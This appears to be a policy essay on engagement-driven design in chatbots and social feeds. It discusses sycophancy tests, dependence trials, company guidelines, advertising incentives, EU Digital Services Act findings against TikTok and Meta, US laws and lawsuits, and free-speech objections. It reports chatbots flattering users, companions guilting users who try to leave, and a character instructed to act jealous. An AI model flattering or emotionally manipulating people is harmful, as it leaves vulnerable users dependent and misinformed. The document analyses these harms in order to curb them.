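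### Tests that can block a release

The last safeguard is to test for harm directly. OpenAI promised such tests for sycophancy after April 2025, and developers could also test whether a chatbot makes people dependent or worse off. These tests can catch a problem whatever its cause, including a bad system prompt.

Users have devised simple checks for sycophancy in chatbots. Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026), in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, analysed posts and comments by about 54,000 people in a Reddit forum about ChatGPT. Some deliberately proposed bad business ideas to see whether the chatbot would object. Others pretended to be a different person, or reworded a question, to see whether the answer changed. A developer could run thousands of such comparisons before every release.

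A test that penalised all affirmation would probably be too strict. Noshin and colleagues found that people dealing with trauma, mental health problems or isolation often wanted affirming replies, and they argue that removing sycophancy entirely may be misguided. Their evidence shows what some forum users valued, not whether it helped them. Even so, a good test should distinguish comforting someone from telling them that a false belief is true.

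*Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) defines harm as leaving people worse off than they would be without the companion or with a more responsibly designed one. A trial testing for dependence could therefore assign people to the proposed chatbot, a more cautious version or no chatbot, then follow their sleep, friendships and mood for several months. Without the no-chatbot group, the trial would miss harm that both versions cause.

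Knox and colleagues propose, as a hypothesis to test, that optimising for engagement could contribute to several harmful traits in companion chatbots, including the lack of a natural end to the relationship. Some users of the companion app Replika feel guilty about leaving, and companions have reportedly described themselves as hurt by or afraid of users leaving. A pre-release test could simulate users saying goodbye and measure how often the chatbot tries to keep them. Knox and colleagues also describe a gentler design in some Tamagotchi digital pets, which grow up, find a partner and leave without dying.

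Detecting rare harms requires large trials. OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. If a new version doubled that rate, a trial with 10,000 people in each group would find, on average, only seven cases with the old version and 14 with the new one. Detecting the difference reliably would take about 34,000 people per group. ChatGPT has enough users for this, but a company should first use simulations to rule out obvious dangers.

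Any of these tests helps only if a bad result can delay a release, which testers' doubts about GPT-4o did not.

### What developers say about engagement

OpenAI said in August 2025 that when people spend less time in ChatGPT, it is often a sign that ChatGPT worked. It also said the chatbot should help people think through questions such as whether to leave a partner, without deciding for them. The company had worked with more than 90 physicians on ways to assess difficult conversations. Under its Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, the models should not flatter users or always agree with them. In October 2025, OpenAI added guidance on supporting users' relationships with other people and avoiding language that encourages isolation or emotional reliance.

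Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, tells Claude not to flatter people or try to increase engagement or reliance for their own sake. Claude should be engaging only in the way that a trusted friend is, by adding something valuable to a person's life. The constitution accepts reliance that the user would endorse on reflection. For instance, someone who asks for code may not want to learn programming.

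These documents govern how a model should behave, but a company can still choose between models based on how many users return. OpenAI's 2025 growth target gave it a reason to do so.

Other companies' product decisions have favoured engagement more strongly. Meta trained its characters to be engaging, and xAI instructed Ani to act jealous and demand adoration. Knox and colleagues cite reporting that Meta's internal rules had explicitly allowed chatbots to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. In November 2025, Character.AI, whose users chat with fictional characters, ended open-ended chats for people under 18. This protects minors but does not change what the company rewards in conversations with adults.

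How a company earns money affects these choices. In a hypothetical example, each message costs a company 1 cent. A subscriber pays $20 a month, while advertisements earn the company 3 cents for every message from a free user.

| Messages per month | Profit from subscriber | Profit from free user |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | $17 | $6 |
| 900 | $11 | $18 |

Charging a flat subscription instead of selling advertising gives a chatbot company a reason to shorten conversations rather than prolong them, but the company still benefits from keeping each customer subscribed. OpenAI argues that people will subscribe for the long term if ChatGPT helps them, which is plausible for someone who uses it for work. But a lonely person may also keep paying for a companion chatbot that makes it harder to find friends.

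In January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would test advertisements in ChatGPT and said it did not optimise for time spent. The following month, Anthropic said that Claude would remain free of advertising, partly because advertising creates an incentive to maximise engagement. Outsiders could judge such promises better if companies published the measures they use to approve new versions.

### The EU's Digital Services Act

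The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires online platforms to explain the main criteria behind their recommendations. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must also offer a feed that does not rely on profiling the user, and must assess and reduce "systemic risks", which include harm to public debate, elections, minors and people's wellbeing.

The duty to explain recommendations does not by itself limit provocative content or compulsive use, because a platform can disclose that it rewards replies and continue to do so. A feed without profiling might reduce both, but Infobae's *La Unión Europea acusó a TikTok de empujar a sus usuarios* (2026) reports an official's estimate that only 0.2% of TikTok users choose one. Verfassungsblog's *Just One More Video…* (2026) puts TikTok's EU audience at 170 million, so that would be about 340,000 people. Most users may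 prefer personalised videos, but many may never have looked for the setting.

The DSA's duty to reduce systemic risks is broad enough to cover both problems, but the European Commission, which enforces it against the largest platforms, has so far used it mainly against compulsive use. In February 2026 the Commission reached a preliminary finding that TikTok's design was addictive. It suggested phasing out infinite scrolling, adding effective screen-time breaks and changing the recommender. In July it reached a similar preliminary finding about Facebook and Instagram. The changes it sought there included making recommendations less engagement-driven (Erkul Dayanç, *EU says Meta's 'addictive' Facebook, Instagram design may breach Digital Services Act*, 2026).

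The European Commission went further in a second finding about TikTok on 6 November. In *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*, it objected that the more someone interacts with a type of video, the more the feed recommends similar ones, even when the subject is sadness, isolation or body image. Martin (2026) reported in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’* that officials described this as the EU's first direct challenge to a major platform's engagement-based recommender. TikTok had identified some of the risks itself, but the Commission thought it had not analysed them properly.

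The Commission's main concern about this "rabbit hole" is repetition. Hundreds of videos about losing weight could worsen an eating disorder, even though a single one may be harmless. The dispute over YouTube was about whether recommendations led people to extremist channels.

The Commission says that TikTok's "not interested" button may not be enough to change the feed, because the system gives priority to viewing time. Khaleej Times' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' design of For You feed* (2026) lists the suggested remedies, which include relying more on explicit preferences and no longer using viewing time to recommend videos. These remedies fit the evidence that people often keep watching things they don't want. But dropping one engagement signal can give the others more influence, as in this invented example:

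| Video | Viewing-time points | Comment points | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calm documentary | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.65 |
| Angry argument | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.60 |

If the platform stops counting viewing time, the argument replaces the documentary in first place because of its comments. A remedy for compulsive viewing could therefore promote provocative content unless the platform also changed the weight on comments. The suggested shift towards explicit preferences would reduce this risk.

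A TikTok spokesperson called the November finding "fundamentally inaccurate" and said users had direct control over their feeds, according to Cybernews' *EU finds TikTok’s recommendation algorithm in breach of DSA*. The findings about TikTok and Meta remain preliminary. If the Commission confirms them, it can fine each company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

Computer Weekly's *European Commission* reports that the Commission issued its first fine under the DSA, of about £104 million, to X in December 2025. That case concerned X's verification badges, advertising records and researchers' access to data, not its ranking. A separate investigation of Meta covers disinformation and the visibility of political content, which could be more relevant to provocative posts. The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation* reports that this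 part of the investigation was still under way at the end of November 2026.

### Opt-outs and defaults in proposed EU law

On 11 November 2026, the Commission proposed the Digital Fairness Act, which would replace the EU's 2005 rules on unfair commercial practices. According to the Society for Computers & Law's *Digital Fairness Act*, EU consumer law would for the first time directly address features designed to maximise engagement. For example, people could switch off endless scrolling. The proposal targets compulsive use and would do little about provocative content, because a feed split into pages can show just as many angry posts.

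Critics object that users would have to turn the features off themselves. The Brussels Times' *European Commission to better protect consumers from online scams* quotes Kathleen Van Brempt, a Belgian member of the European Parliament, as saying that a hidden "off" switch puts all the responsibility on users. Her political group wants addictive features to stay off until users agree to them, and non-personalised recommendations to be the default.

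TikTok's 0.2% figure supports the critics' view that few people will change a default. However, giving up all personalisation is a bigger sacrifice than giving up endless scrolling, so more people might use the new switch. The Commission could test different defaults on randomly chosen users before deciding how much choice an "off" switch provides.

Lisa Dittmer, an Amnesty International researcher, argues in *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media* (2026) for binding design rules instead of small fixes. Dittmer cites Amnesty's studies of how TikTok's feed drew children who watched mental health videos towards depressive and suicidal content. Binding rules would avoid negotiating each platform's design separately, but they could also lock in a remedy that later proves ineffective.

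The Digital Fairness Act is still a proposal, and the European Parliament and member states have not yet taken positions on it. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, leave open how well it would protect people who use AI agents. The EU's existing AI Act bans manipulative techniques that distort people's behaviour and cause significant harm. This ban might cover a chatbot that hides the dangers of gambling, but it would be hard to apply to everyday flattery.

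### American laws and lawsuits

Several American states have focused on minors. In 2024, New York and California passed laws that restrict feeds personalised with a minor's data unless a parent consents. Minors can still see posts from accounts they follow. The laws are mainly meant to curb compulsive use, but they could also reduce provocative content by removing posts that a ranking selects for engagement. A possible drawback is that minors would see more content from untrustworthy sources, as users did in the Facebook experiment.

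State laws on companion chatbots address a narrower set of dangers. A New York law that took effect in November 2025 requires companies to respond to signs of suicidal thoughts and to remind users that they are not talking to a person. California's law, in force since January 2026, also requires companies to remind minors at least every three hours to take a break. Breaks may reduce compulsive use, but neither law stops a company from training a companion on users' approval or directly addresses flattery or political provocation.

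Section 230, a US federal law, generally protects social media platforms from liability for what users post, so lawsuits often focus on design features such as autoplay and notifications. In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in designing their platforms and awarded damages to a young woman who said she had become addicted as a child. The verdict concerned one person's compulsive use and did not establish that engagement ranking harms most users or that provocative posts caused the woman's harm.

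Settlements can also change a platform. TechCentral.ie's *Meta bows to EU pressure, pledges two-click reporting of illegal content* reports that Meta agreed in August 2026 to pay nearly $16.7 billion to settle a case brought by most US states, which had accused it of deliberately designing features that hooked children and of concealing research on the harm. TikTok agreed in September to pay Alabama at least $100 million and introduce time limits and other restrictions for teenagers, according to Khaleej Times. Those restrictions address compulsive use. Neither settlement is a legal finding that the accusations were true.

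### The free-speech objection

Platforms argue that choosing and ordering posts is expression, like a newspaper editor's choice of front-page stories. If so, a government that dictates the ranking interferes with free speech. It could also use that power to hide criticism of itself. Users also have an interest in seeing posts that officials consider divisive, such as calls to protest.

The US Supreme Court partly accepted the platforms' argument in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024). It said that a platform engages in expression when it selects and arranges posts according to its own standards, but it did not decide whether the Constitution protects feeds that respond only to users' behaviour. Companies may therefore struggle to defend a feed as editorial judgement while also arguing that it simply reflects what users do.

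Regulators reply that they regulate design, not content. TRT World's *EU asks TikTok to change 'addictive design', Snapchat next on radar* quotes Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier as saying that, under the DSA, "We're not looking at individual content". A limit on autoplay or a ban on using viewing time as a ranking signal supports this reply, because either would apply equally to cookery videos and political speeches. An order to show fewer angry posts would be much harder to defend on these grounds, because someone would have to judge the posts' content.

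The Commission's November case against TikTok falls between these examples. The Commission identifies harm partly by subject, such as body image, but most of its suggested remedies would apply to every video. American courts have also struggled with the distinction. In September 2025, a federal appeals court let most of California's law on minors' feeds stand for the time being, but blocked a rule that hid like counts by default. The court considered that rule a restriction on content, though many people would call a like counter a design feature.

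The distinction is even harder to draw for chatbots, because the product itself writes the words. The mother of a 14-year-old boy who died by suicide after using Character.AI filed a lawsuit, which a federal judge in Florida allowed to proceed in May 2025. The judge said she was not prepared, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before an appeals court could decide the question. Even if courts do protect what chatbots write, a rule requiring companies to test for dependence before release would be easier to defend than one telling a chatbot which opinions to express.
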